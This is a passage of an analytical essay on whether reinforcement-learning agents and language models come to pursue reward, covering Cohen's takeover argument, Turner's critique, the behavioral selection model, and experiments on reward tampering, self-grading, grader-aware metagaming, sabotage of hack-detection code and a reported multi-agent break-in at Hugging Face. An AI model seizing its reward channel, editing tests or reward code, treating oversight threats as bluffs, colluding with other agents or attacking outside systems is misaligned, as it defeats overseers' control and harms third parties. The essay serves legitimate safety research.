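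After dealing with people, the agent would turn to more remote dangers, such as comets and cosmic rays. Cohen imagines an agent that could raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. If a failure would mean losing the whole million years of reward, the improvement adds an expected eleven months or so of full reward. The agent gives up no reward to get it, because its reward no longer depends on doing any work. Further protection always slightly lowers the risk of losing reward, and always takes energy, which people need for things like growing food.

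The proximal model and the risk of interference both matter to the argument. Suppose the reward is a number that a person types in to report how satisfied she is. An agent convinced of the distal model wants her to be satisfied, which she is unlikely to be if it takes over the world. An agent convinced of the proximal model cares only about the typed number, so it treats her disapproval as one more threat to that number.

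Whether seizure succeeds depends on the last two assumptions, and neither concerns what the agent observes. The assumption about a rich action space puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that an agent could not gain control. Cohen thinks his Boxed Myopic AI design could meet that burden. In that design, the agent and its operator are sealed in a room together for one episode, the agent cares only about reward within that episode, and the episode ends if anything threatens the seal. Under the assumption about beating weaker opponents, people would lose a contest over energy and infrastructure. Both assumptions would hold equally for a capable agent with some other aim. A commenter on the essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of its reward button anyway, if only so that nobody could change its values in ways it did not endorse.

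Cohen also considers whether other artificial agents could guard against the first one. He argues that the first agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and that they would have no reason to refuse. This argument again depends on the guards maximizing a reward that another agent can promise them. A guard that had learned to spot intrusions but had no interest in reward would gain nothing from the deal.

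### Cohen's answer to Turner and Ringer

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect policy-gradient training to produce an agent that pursues reward, and Ringer takes up the same theme in a post on selection. When the interviewers at Hear This Idea asked Cohen about both posts, he suggested setting aside the word "reward" for a moment. He said that what matters is whether the agent treats some of its observations as evidence about what it should be trying to achieve. If it does, it can interfere with those observations, whether or not we call them reward.

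Cohen's main example is an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, each of them 50 times. In the first few rounds of each game, it has to guess what might earn points and test its guesses. In the remaining rounds, it uses what it learned. It cannot test its guesses without reading the score, so any agent that succeeds at the whole series must be maximizing a score that it observes. Cohen also gives a shorter version of the argument, that an agent is unlikely to collect reward far better than any person unless it is trying to.

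The bandit experiments support the claim that such an agent has to see its score. But most tasks are not like a series of new games. An agent that has played one game a million times can play it very well from habit, and Cohen accepts that for some narrow tasks a policy needs no reasoning about reward. He would describe such a policy as convinced that reward comes from winning, while Turner or Ringer might say it just wants to win. Cohen says both descriptions mean the same thing, but he prefers his own because it draws attention to how strong a bias the policy must have.

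The essay reproduces a Twitter exchange in which Cohen presented the series of games to critics. They answered that an agent could succeed as people do, by starting with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revising them as it plays. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, this amounts to deliberately optimizing reward. He added that an agent that had found this strategy effective in new games would at least consider it in other settings, and would find that it worked there too.

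This last step is the weakest. A language model trained with GRPO on competition mathematics sees no score in any episode, so it can't use a strategy that depends on reading the score. It would need a substitute, such as its own guess about how the grader works. Cohen nevertheless applies his conclusion to these systems. He writes that when developers take a network that imitates people and train it further with policy gradients, they introduce an incentive to gain power that the original lacked, unless a penalty keeps the new network close to the original. That may be true of the plan that would earn the most reward in principle. But his own agent discovers the plan by forming two competing models and running an experiment to distinguish them, and it observes its reward throughout.

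Cohen also replies that agents which see no reward in deployment will be of limited use in some contexts. He was discussing agents that learn to fetch a star in a game where the star is always on the right of the screen. Some of them keep going right when the star is on the left. An agent that could see its reward would switch to fetching the star if it went right and got no reward.

Language models do a lot of useful work without any such number, because their users tell them what to do. In Cohen's broad sense of "reward", though, an instruction also counts, because it is evidence about the goal. Hardly any useful assistant lacks reward in this sense, so it is easy to accept that useful agents must observe it, but this no longer shows that they try to maximize what they observe. An agent can't maximize an instruction to summarize a report. It could at most replace the instruction with an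 easier one, and it would have reason to do so only if it counted obeying its latest input as success, regardless of who wrote it.

### When a user says "perfect, that's great"

Cohen's example of reward without a number is a chat assistant whose users sometimes answer "perfect, that's great". The assistant might never consider that reward could be anything but hearing such words. He calls such an assistant a "perfect, that's great" maximizer. If it hears its users through a microphone, it has a reason to control what the microphone picks up.

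A user's words do count as evidence about the goal. If she asks for a short summary, receives a page and replies "shorter", the assistant learns something about what she wants, and if she calls the next version "perfect", it learns that version was right. Both remarks arrive while the assistant can still act on them, so it could also experiment with them and see the results.

In that case, the assistant uses the remark as evidence but doesn't pursue it as a goal. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" suggests a test for this, since it requires that the agent reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose an assistant can either write a good summary that the user will take without comment, or skip the summary and ask the user to type "perfect", which she will do. Cohen's maximizer would ask her to type it, while an assistant that used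 her remarks only to learn what length she preferred would write the summary.

The grader that trains an assistant is currently usually separate from the conversation, so a user's thanks are at best correlated with the training reward. If training rewarded answers that were followed by thanks, it could favour an assistant that tried to elicit thanks, or equally one that wrote better summaries. The fact that the assistant sees the thanks in its input does not determine which one training favours.

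### Evidence about a goal that is already fixed

An agent can depend heavily on goal evidence and still gain nothing by forging it. Suppose an agent has to serve a visitor tea or coffee. It thinks she is equally likely to want either, and it counts only serving the drink she wants as success. If it asks her and mishears one answer in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it instead plays a recording of the word "tea" into its own microphone, it knows that the recording is no evidence of what she wants, so it succeeds only 50% of the time. By contrast, an agent that counted hearing "that's right" as success would play a recording of those words and succeed every time, whichever drink it served.

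*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process like the first agent's "uninfluenceable", meaning that the agent cannot manipulate it, and compares such learning to ordinary Bayesian updating about a fact. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* goes further and assumes the agent never perceives the true reward. The agent can still plan by using its own estimate of the reward's expected value. So evidence can inform an agent's goal without being what the agent maximizes, as in Everitt and Hutter's agent that treated reward as evidence about a true utility function.

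Cohen objects that somebody has to set the goal in the first place. The agent in the example was certain from the start that success meant serving the drink the visitor wanted. If it had to learn this from what it observed, it would also have to consider that success meant hearing certain words. Cohen's essay argues that other kinds of evidence about the goal have the same problem. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends that an agent judge plans by its present reward function, to protect that function. Such an agent could still forge the observations that go into the function.

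Inverse reinforcement learning replaces reward with observations of human behaviour, from which the agent infers what people are trying to achieve. The agent could model people as choosing actions to bring about good results and avoid harm (the distal model), or to get a record of human-like actions into the agent's machine (the proximal model). An agent that adopted the proximal model would take over the machine and keep entering such records. Cohen admits that this model seems less plausible at the outset than "reward is what the camera sees", so the agent may never take it seriously enough to test it.

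## Whether training can produce a policy that pursues a reward it never sees

A language model trained with GRPO never receives its reward as input, so it can't run the experiment with the paper and the camera on that reward. Training might still make such a model pursue reward, if the weight updates happened to build that goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that they probably would not. Critics have since disputed almost every step of his argument, and he has given up one himself.

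### Turner's argument

Turner imagines a robot much like the office cleaner, whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. He suggests dropping the word "reward", which suggests something pleasant, and calling the signal a "cognition-updater", since its effect is to change how the robot's network computes. His argument then comes down to four premises:

1. Policy-gradient training uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to rewarded actions.
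2. Early in training, the policy's computations concern rubbish, bins and walls, and none of them concern reward.
3. By the time the policy can understand the button, training has already given it other goals, such as putting rubbish away.
4. A policy with such goals would see that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, so it would leave the button alone.

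Turner concludes that the policy will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He allows that reward may become a weaker, secondary value.

By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer must both earn a lot of reward and prefer it to the completed task. In his example, such a person would choose the reward signal that pizza triggers in the brain over the pizza itself. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without any internal representation of reward. If every rewarded action also completes the task, a high training score can't show that a policy meets the definition.

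Turner restricts the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. He expects to reach similar conclusions about many planners, but not about AIXI, which he agrees would kill its operators and wirehead forever unless its reward function were something like a constant. He thinks this has little practical relevance because, as far as he knows, real systems trained by reinforcement learning don't approach AIXI as they improve.

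Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest return. In value iteration, for example, a program stores a value for every state and repeatedly updates each one using the values of neighbouring states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that lies 100 steps away eventually adds about 370 to the value of the present state. In Turner's example, such an agent would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a very rewarding drug. But an agent that learns from its own experience would have to try every action to get the same guarantee, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Training may therefore optimize a policy for reward without producing one that earns the highest possible reward, or one that chooses its actions in order to get reward.

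Turner also thinks designers should ask which computations a reward will build, though they often treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. They already ask this when they use reward shaping, where they reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves.

Planners that rely on trained networks are a disputed case. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches ahead much as MuZero does. Turner holds that the network it uses to judge positions may favour something that accompanied winning in the past, such as capturing pieces, so the system as a whole need not aim at reward. One critic replies that the search corrects such errors as it looks further ahead. Go programs that search this way give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depends only on who wins. The answer may depend on how much of the computation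 is search, which Turner himself names as the probable key factor.

### What an update can build

The first premise describes the REINFORCE update well, since reward enters it only as a multiplier. Turner first wrote, more narrowly, that reward strengthens computations the network already performs. He changed the wording later in 2022 because updates can also create new computations, as when a network that starts as random numbers learns to recognize images.

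A language model at first tracks only which words occur together, but later learns what many of them mean. If updates can create new computations like this, they might also create ones about reward. Turner responds with the example of a robot in a maze. To make the robot turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, training has to build features that distinguish exits from walls. It has no comparable need for a feature that represents a number in a computer elsewhere, if that number goes up exactly when the robot reaches the exit. This argument is convincing for the maze but weaker for a task whose grader makes mistakes, because a feature that predicts those mistakes can increase reward in ways that a feature representing the task cannot.

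A commenter on LessWrong raises a different objection, that REINFORCE itself may have no goal but can train a network that does. In the commenter's example, only the left of two levers gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left, and if someone swaps the levers after training ends, it keeps choosing left forever. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, like RL², chooses the wrong lever a few times after the swap, gets no reward, and switches to the other, even though its weights stay fixed.

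Probability theory gives the number of failures the network should wait for before changing levers. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the odds start at 500 to 1 against a recent swap, four failures in a row bring them to about 2 to 1 against, and a fifth makes them about 2 to 1 in favour. A network that changes levers after the fifth failure acts as if it had a model of the levers and chose the one with the higher expected reward. Since the algorithm that trained it is model-free, Turner's restriction to model-free methods does not exclude planners from his argument.

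It is less clear than the objection suggests how common such networks are. One contributor to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, argues that any intelligent policy produced by deep reinforcement learning must learn while it runs, because a system that couldn't learn quickly would hardly count as intelligent. But the contributor treats whether the network's weights encode a search algorithm as a separate question. A robot can learn the layout of an office in one evening without searching for the plan that earns the most reward.

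The recurrent network with the levers also receives its rewards as input. If reward were used only in training, the network would need some other clue to which lever is rewarded. The LessWrong commenter points out that a network with an input showing the rewarded lever would learn to use it, and could then change levers without a single failure. If that clue were a lamp above the rewarded lever, visible through a camera, the network would find the right lever every time without ever observing a reward.

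A network that learns to choose the rewarded lever, which a lamp marks during training, need not be pursuing reward, because following the lamp would produce the same choices. If someone hung the lamp over the wrong lever after training, the network would presumably keep following it. A language model often has many more clues to its reward, such as visible tests and what it has read about graders. If it combined these into an estimate of its score, and ignored a clue when the others contradicted it, it would be much closer to a reward-seeking policy than the network that follows the lamp.

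### What a pretrained model already knows

Turner defended his second premise by asking why reward should get special attention. If a robot puts rubbish away in a blue room, training could in principle strengthen the thought that tidying up will lead to a blue wall. In 2022 he saw no more reason to worry about robots becoming obsessed with reward than with blue walls, which nobody worries about.

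The comparison does not hold for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers pretrain the network to predict an enormous amount of text, including explanations of reinforcement learning and arguments about whether AI systems will seize their reward. Nothing in particular would lead a robot to connect tidying with the colour of a wall, but a language model given a coding problem with unit tests has already been trained on a great deal of text about people trying to pass tests.

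Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. In 2025 he wrote that he had failed to see that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He no longer endorses the argument that reward-seeking must begin early, when the policy knows nothing about reward. That argument fitted his picture of people, who come to care about friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, but a language model learns about reward during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins.

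Two other things have raised his estimate of the danger. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and may conform to it once they classify themselves as such systems. They are also easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer might get one just by asking. But he doesn't count models that cheat on unit tests as evidence that he was wrong, because he regards that as specification gaming. He still predicts that training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

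Pretraining also gives a model many concepts besides reward. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that because models have to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty so early, these concepts are more likely to shape their motivations. The essay grants that a model can understand a concept without caring about it, and a model can likewise understand reward without caring about it. Pretraining removes Turner's reason for ruling out reward as a goal, but it also makes many rival goals available.

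### Selection for high scores

Even if other goals come first, as the third premise holds, they may not last, because training keeps selecting for high scores. Some critics therefore expect a sophisticated policy that does whatever it thinks will score well to outperform one that simply tries to complete the task, and they expect gradient descent to move the network towards the score-seeking policy. Cohen similarly argues that an agent is unlikely to collect far more reward than any person unless it is trying to.

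An invented example gives an idea of how strong this pressure is. A language model answers coding problems, and a single weight sets the chance $p$ that it works out what the grader will accept instead of what the user needs. On most problems both approaches lead to the same program, which passes. On a share $s$ of the problems the tests contain an error, and only a program aimed at the grader passes. As in the toy case with REINFORCE, the expected gradient on the weight is the gap in reward times $p(1-p)$:

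$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = s\,p(1-p)$$

The table shows how many updates the model needs before it aims at the grader half the time, with a learning rate of 1 and exact gradients.

| Share of problems with faulty tests | Starts by aiming at the grader 1 time in 1,000 | Starts by aiming at the grader 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Never |
| 1% | about 100,000 | about 1,300 |
| 10% | about 10,000 | about 130 |

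A perfect grader creates no pressure towards reward-seeking. One of Turner's critics thinks such graders will be rare, because reward will differ from the intended result unless designers take extraordinary care. With a faulty grader, the model's starting point matters a great deal, so Turner's concession about pretraining also strengthens the selection argument.

Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything correlated with it. Suppose a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for pursuing reward. The faulty tests in the table don't rule out such alternatives to reward pursuit, because they count only against a policy that always writes what the user needs. A model with a habit of copying the expected outputs into its program whenever the tests look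 odd would pass the same problems with no general interest in its score.

Turner's other reply concerns evolution. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, but most people don't organize their lives around that number. So a process can select for something without producing agents who pursue it. A critic answered that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. The critic added that if one policy gets a lower training loss than another, this is already a good reason to expect gradient descent to find it. Turner allowed that this might be a good argument for expecting the result, but said it didn't explain how training would produce it.

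Evolution is an imperfect guide here. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them care about it directly, whereas a pretrained model has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* counts this early access to human concepts among the notable differences between AI training and natural selection. The comparison with evolution shows that selection doesn't guarantee a reward-seeking policy, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely one is.

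### Keeping away from the button

The fourth premise relies on a policy's partial control over its own training data. In another of Turner's examples, an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would make it care about blueberries and therefore get fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. The training algorithm then has no blueberry episode to learn from. The formula for the coding model shows the same effect, since the gradient is zero when $p$ is zero, however large the reward.

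People treat vices in much the same way. Turner points out that long before people knew about the brain's reward circuits, they had noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it.

Critics find the agent in the maze implausible. If it can predict how the blueberry would change it, it can presumably also predict the reward, and then it should go and get the blueberry. One critic expects EfficientZero, a later planner of the MuZero type, to do that. A participant sympathetic to Turner replied that a planner's learned value function steers its behaviour and may not match the reward. The critics have the better argument when the agent is a planner that chooses actions by accurately predicted reward. But a policy network has no built-in step that turns a prediction of reward into an action, so it can predict the blueberry's reward and still not pursue it.

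A more practical difficulty is that the policy must understand its training before it happens to press the button. If a robot hits the button by accident while exploring, the training algorithm makes it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee this effect. That is harder with a coding agent, which may come across an editable test file at any point in training.

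Unlike Turner's conclusion, the fourth premise also implies that a policy avoiding the button to protect its goals has the same reason to avoid low scores, because low scores change its weights too. If the policy understands its training well enough, it will try to score highly whatever its goals are.

### Three policies with the same score

More recently, researchers have studied which motivations would produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training, and how they would differ afterwards. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, for example, treats a network's motivations as patterns of thought that compete for influence over what the system does once developers deploy it. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes during training lead the training process to keep it.

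*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, describes three families of motivation that would do well in this competition. Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Schemers want influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges are collections of narrower aims, such as hardcoding the answers to tests and flattering the user, that together earn a high score on the training tasks. A perfectly adapted member of any family would exploit a faulty grader whenever it could.

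A policy that aims only at the task can score as well as one that pursues reward if the grader is perfect. Otherwise it loses points on the problems the grader scores wrongly. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mentions a technique called inoculation prompting that can narrow the gap. Developers tell the model during training to exploit the grader, so a model that aims to follow instructions can still get a high score.

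Suppose the office supervisor now grades perfectly, pressing her button exactly when a spot is clean. Training produces three robots that each earn 40 presses a shift. The first aims at clean offices, the second at the number in the basement log, and the third at filling the building with plants. The third cleans because a low score would lead the training algorithm to change its weights, which might remove that goal. Their equal scores give the algorithm no basis for selecting one robot over another, but the robots can behave differently once conditions change.

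| Situation after training | Aims at clean offices | Aims at the log | Aims at plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor scores the shift as before | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| The robot can edit the log | Cleans | Edits the log | Edits the log only if that helps it get plants later |
| Nobody can ever score or retrain the robot again | Cleans | Hard to predict | Brings in plants |

The robot that aims at the log is hard to predict in the last row because no score is left to pursue. Redwood Research thinks such a policy might well act as though it were still in training.

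If scores can't determine which of these motivations training produces, something else about training must. Redwood Research suggests simplicity, because a single goal that applies to every task is reinforced by every task, while each part of a kludge is reinforced only occasionally. Turner noted this possibility in 2022. A policy that thinks about reward can use the same thought to solve mazes and write sonnets, whereas its knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes. But he added that training would select just as strongly for policies that simply do the rewarded activities.

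Simplicity also counts somewhat against the robot that wants plants, because it has to remember that the score is only a means and stop seeking it when doing so no longer helps it get plants. Training never uses the reasoning about when to stop, so that reasoning may be lost, leaving a robot that wants the score for its own sake. These are informal arguments about how networks generalize, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

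A fitness-seeker might aim to survive training and be used by developers, even if that sometimes meant giving up reward. PPO's clipping could favour such a policy, because beyond a certain point a larger return doesn't make an action any more likely. A policy that gambles on rare, enormous returns may gain less influence than one that earns smaller returns more reliably, even if the gambling policy's average return is higher.

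Developers could try to tell these motivations apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they give the model real control over its own training inside a sealed-off system and watch what it does. A policy that cared only about present reward would set the reward to its maximum if it believed the offer of control. A policy that wanted to stay in use would behave well, since misbehaviour might lead developers to stop using it. Training against the models that failed might produce a policy that no longer believed such offers, or one that cared more about staying in use than about reward.

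Selection during training may not be the final influence on an AI system's motivations either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which could be the main cause of what AI systems end up wanting. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motivations could also change while a system is in use, for instance through context that several copies share. A test at the start of deployment would miss such changes.

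AIXI's formula makes it pursue reward by definition, but no such formula governs a policy when only its training algorithm received the reward. Turner was right to reject the argument that such a policy must pursue reward simply because reinforcement learning produced it. His critics have shown how it could still learn to, most plausibly if it already has the concept of reward and its grader makes mistakes worth exploiting. Whether any trained model has done so is an empirical question, and the most direct evidence would come from making a model choose between getting the score and completing the task.

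## What experiments and incidents show about reward-seeking in trained models

The oldest experiments on this question let agents see and move the objects that stored their reward. Most newer ones study language models that receive no reward as input and can only infer what their grader rewards. An agent that can forge its reward may learn to do so from training alone, so its tampering is weak evidence about its aims. A model that changes its behaviour to suit a grader it has never observed provides better evidence, provided that nothing else explains the change.

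### Feedback an agent can carry away

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world from DeepMind in which no separate channel carries reward. A feedback program stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads it from there. If the agent pushes the block that the program moves, the reading is wrong only until the program next updates it, but if the agent pushes the other block, the reference point, every later reading is wrong too. The agent's task is to collect apples, and a small one adds 1 to the reward once. Shifting the reference block by five units could add 5 at every step.

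Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved but give no counts. The first learned from the stored reward. It ignored the apples, walked straight to the blocks and carried them about. The second received a demonstrator's recommended action through the block instead of a reward, and learned to copy it. It gathered apples and left the block alone, although fixing the block in place would have made the demonstrator easier to imitate. The third received a rating for each action and maximized it one step at a time. It gathered apples until its route took it next to a block, then picked the block up.

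All three agents had the readings in their input, so the first agent observed its reward. But the forged number also went to the training algorithm, so the agent may have carried the blocks out of habit, without predicting any reward, like the office robot that presses its own button.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, took the question to language models. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, from flattering a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a task outside this training, in which it could open and edit code that supposedly computed its own reward. The model saw the code but received no reward as input. It edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained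 only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. (Turner gives a lower count for the trained model, 8 in about 33,000.)

Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, since the model almost never touched a reward function that was plainly open to abuse. But the comparison with the helpful model suggests that practice at gaming made tampering more likely. However, a model that has learned to alter checklists may alter a reward file because it too records how well the work went.

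### A model that marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in a sentence. In one version, the model answered and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and this grade was its reward, so it controlled its reward directly. In another, the model also graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. A control version had no self-grading.

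On summaries, the Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 when it set the reward itself, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. A model can learn both to do a task and to inflate its grades, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it kept 75% accuracy.

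Africa and Ting also prove that an optimal agent would always choose manipulation here. They assume that manipulation is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most $r$ on average, where $r$ is below 1. Choosing honest work for one step then loses the agent at least $1 - r$ in expected reward, however much weight it gives to later steps. Unlike the ten-step planner, this agent needs no protection, because nobody in the model can take the grade away.

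The trained models behaved as the proof predicts, but they may not have followed its reasoning. REINFORCE strengthens any grade above the baseline, however bad the summary, so a model can learn to write high grades by habit. The two self-grading versions used the same prompt, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether the grade counted. That difference affected the model through changes to its weights, so the experiment shows how training-only reward can produce tampering without a policy that seeks reward.

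### Learning about the grader from documents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to producing a policy that represents its grader. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases left out of this later training, so it could not have learned every trick by being rewarded for it. It had never observed a reward for those tricks either, and had only read that reward models supposedly favor them.

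The researchers built this model on purpose, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such policies. But it counters Ringer's argument from the missing reward signal, because the model learned from text what graders reward and acted on that knowledge.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on Anthropic's coding environments, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other settings. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

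Both versions of the training rewarded the model for the same cheats. If the training had simply taught the model to want reward, a sentence in the prompt should not have changed its behavior elsewhere so much. More likely, a model that cheats against instructions learns something general about what kind of model it is, though it may also learn to pursue reward.

### Reasoning about a grader nobody mentioned

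More recent evidence comes from ordinary training. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, examined a part of the reinforcement learning of the company's reasoning model o3 that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning by a model about feedback or oversight outside the story in its prompt. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of its answers to an earlier private survey. It reasoned about which answers would "maximize final reward" and added that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

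Metagaming increased over this training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. A narrower measure, how often the model said during an alignment test that it might be in one, rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, since in a test where the model must decide whether to falsify safety records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its working environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

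Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during training, so faulty tests should have created only weak pressure towards reward-seeking. But thinking about a grader can also help a model with honest work, for instance when a coding task is ambiguous and the model has to work out what the tests probably check. Training could have reinforced that kind of reasoning even if it rarely rewarded cheating.

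Other models show a related trend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, averaged across models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming on all but one of its evaluations. The paper also warns that a model may come to express a line of reasoning more often without following it more often. This warning applies equally to o3.

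In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a hint about the grader conflicts with the user's instruction. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also decoded hints written in Brainfuck, a deliberately obscure programming language. When the prompt contained a threat of human review of its reasoning, it still followed the hint in some trials, and in some of these it reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

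One commenter thinks such behaviour fits a model that wants reward in the current episode, because a model protecting a long-term goal would be unlikely to expose itself for so little gain. The post's author replies that exposure may carry little risk, since companies rarely respond to such misbehaviour with expensive retraining, and a capable model could know that. After safety training, the finished o3 followed the hint less often. The other tests also leave it unclear whether that training removed the tendency or hid it. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the test about safety records, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where high scores would block the model's deployment.

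### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A model's statements about reward are easier to interpret if changing its beliefs about its grader also changes its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints from the same o3 training run. They trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. For a second copy, the two styles were swapped.

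The parties' preferences must conflict, because if the documents said only that the grader liked a style, a helpful model might reasonably conclude that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues also limited the documents to what each party prefers and left out any account of how models behave, because a model could simply imitate such an account. The test prompts did not need to state the grader's preferences, since the model had learned them in training.

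Let $p_1$ be how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader wants that style and the other party does not, and $p_2$ how often it uses the style when it believes the reverse. The measure is the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Log-odds let us compare styles a model uses often with styles it hardly ever uses.

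The tests covered three harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. Over its training, o3 increasingly favoured the grader over the other party, whether that party was users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have widened that gap too, which is strong evidence that training made o3 more sensitive to its grader in particular.

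Højmark and colleagues then tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its coding task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
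| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The documents had a large effect in the other condition, where the model mostly kept its promise because it had learned that honesty would be rewarded, despite the leaders' supposed preference. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

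Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it usually identified that party correctly. But a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to its weak training, though it could also mean that the method somewhat overstates loyalty to graders. Such a bias would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the belief training may have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

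Two more models, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with tests the models could edit, were also more responsive to the grader. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preference about a coding style and other parties' preferences, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a fixed habit of editing tests would not explain the increase.

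Højmark and colleagues also summarize evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. A monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A policy that never observes its reward can therefore represent the grader and use that representation to score better. This does not settle whether the model has a high score as its goal, because an honest coder who knew what the tests covered would also score better.

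### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than a thousand transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be looking more for information about how the benchmark's scorer worked than for the answers to its tasks.

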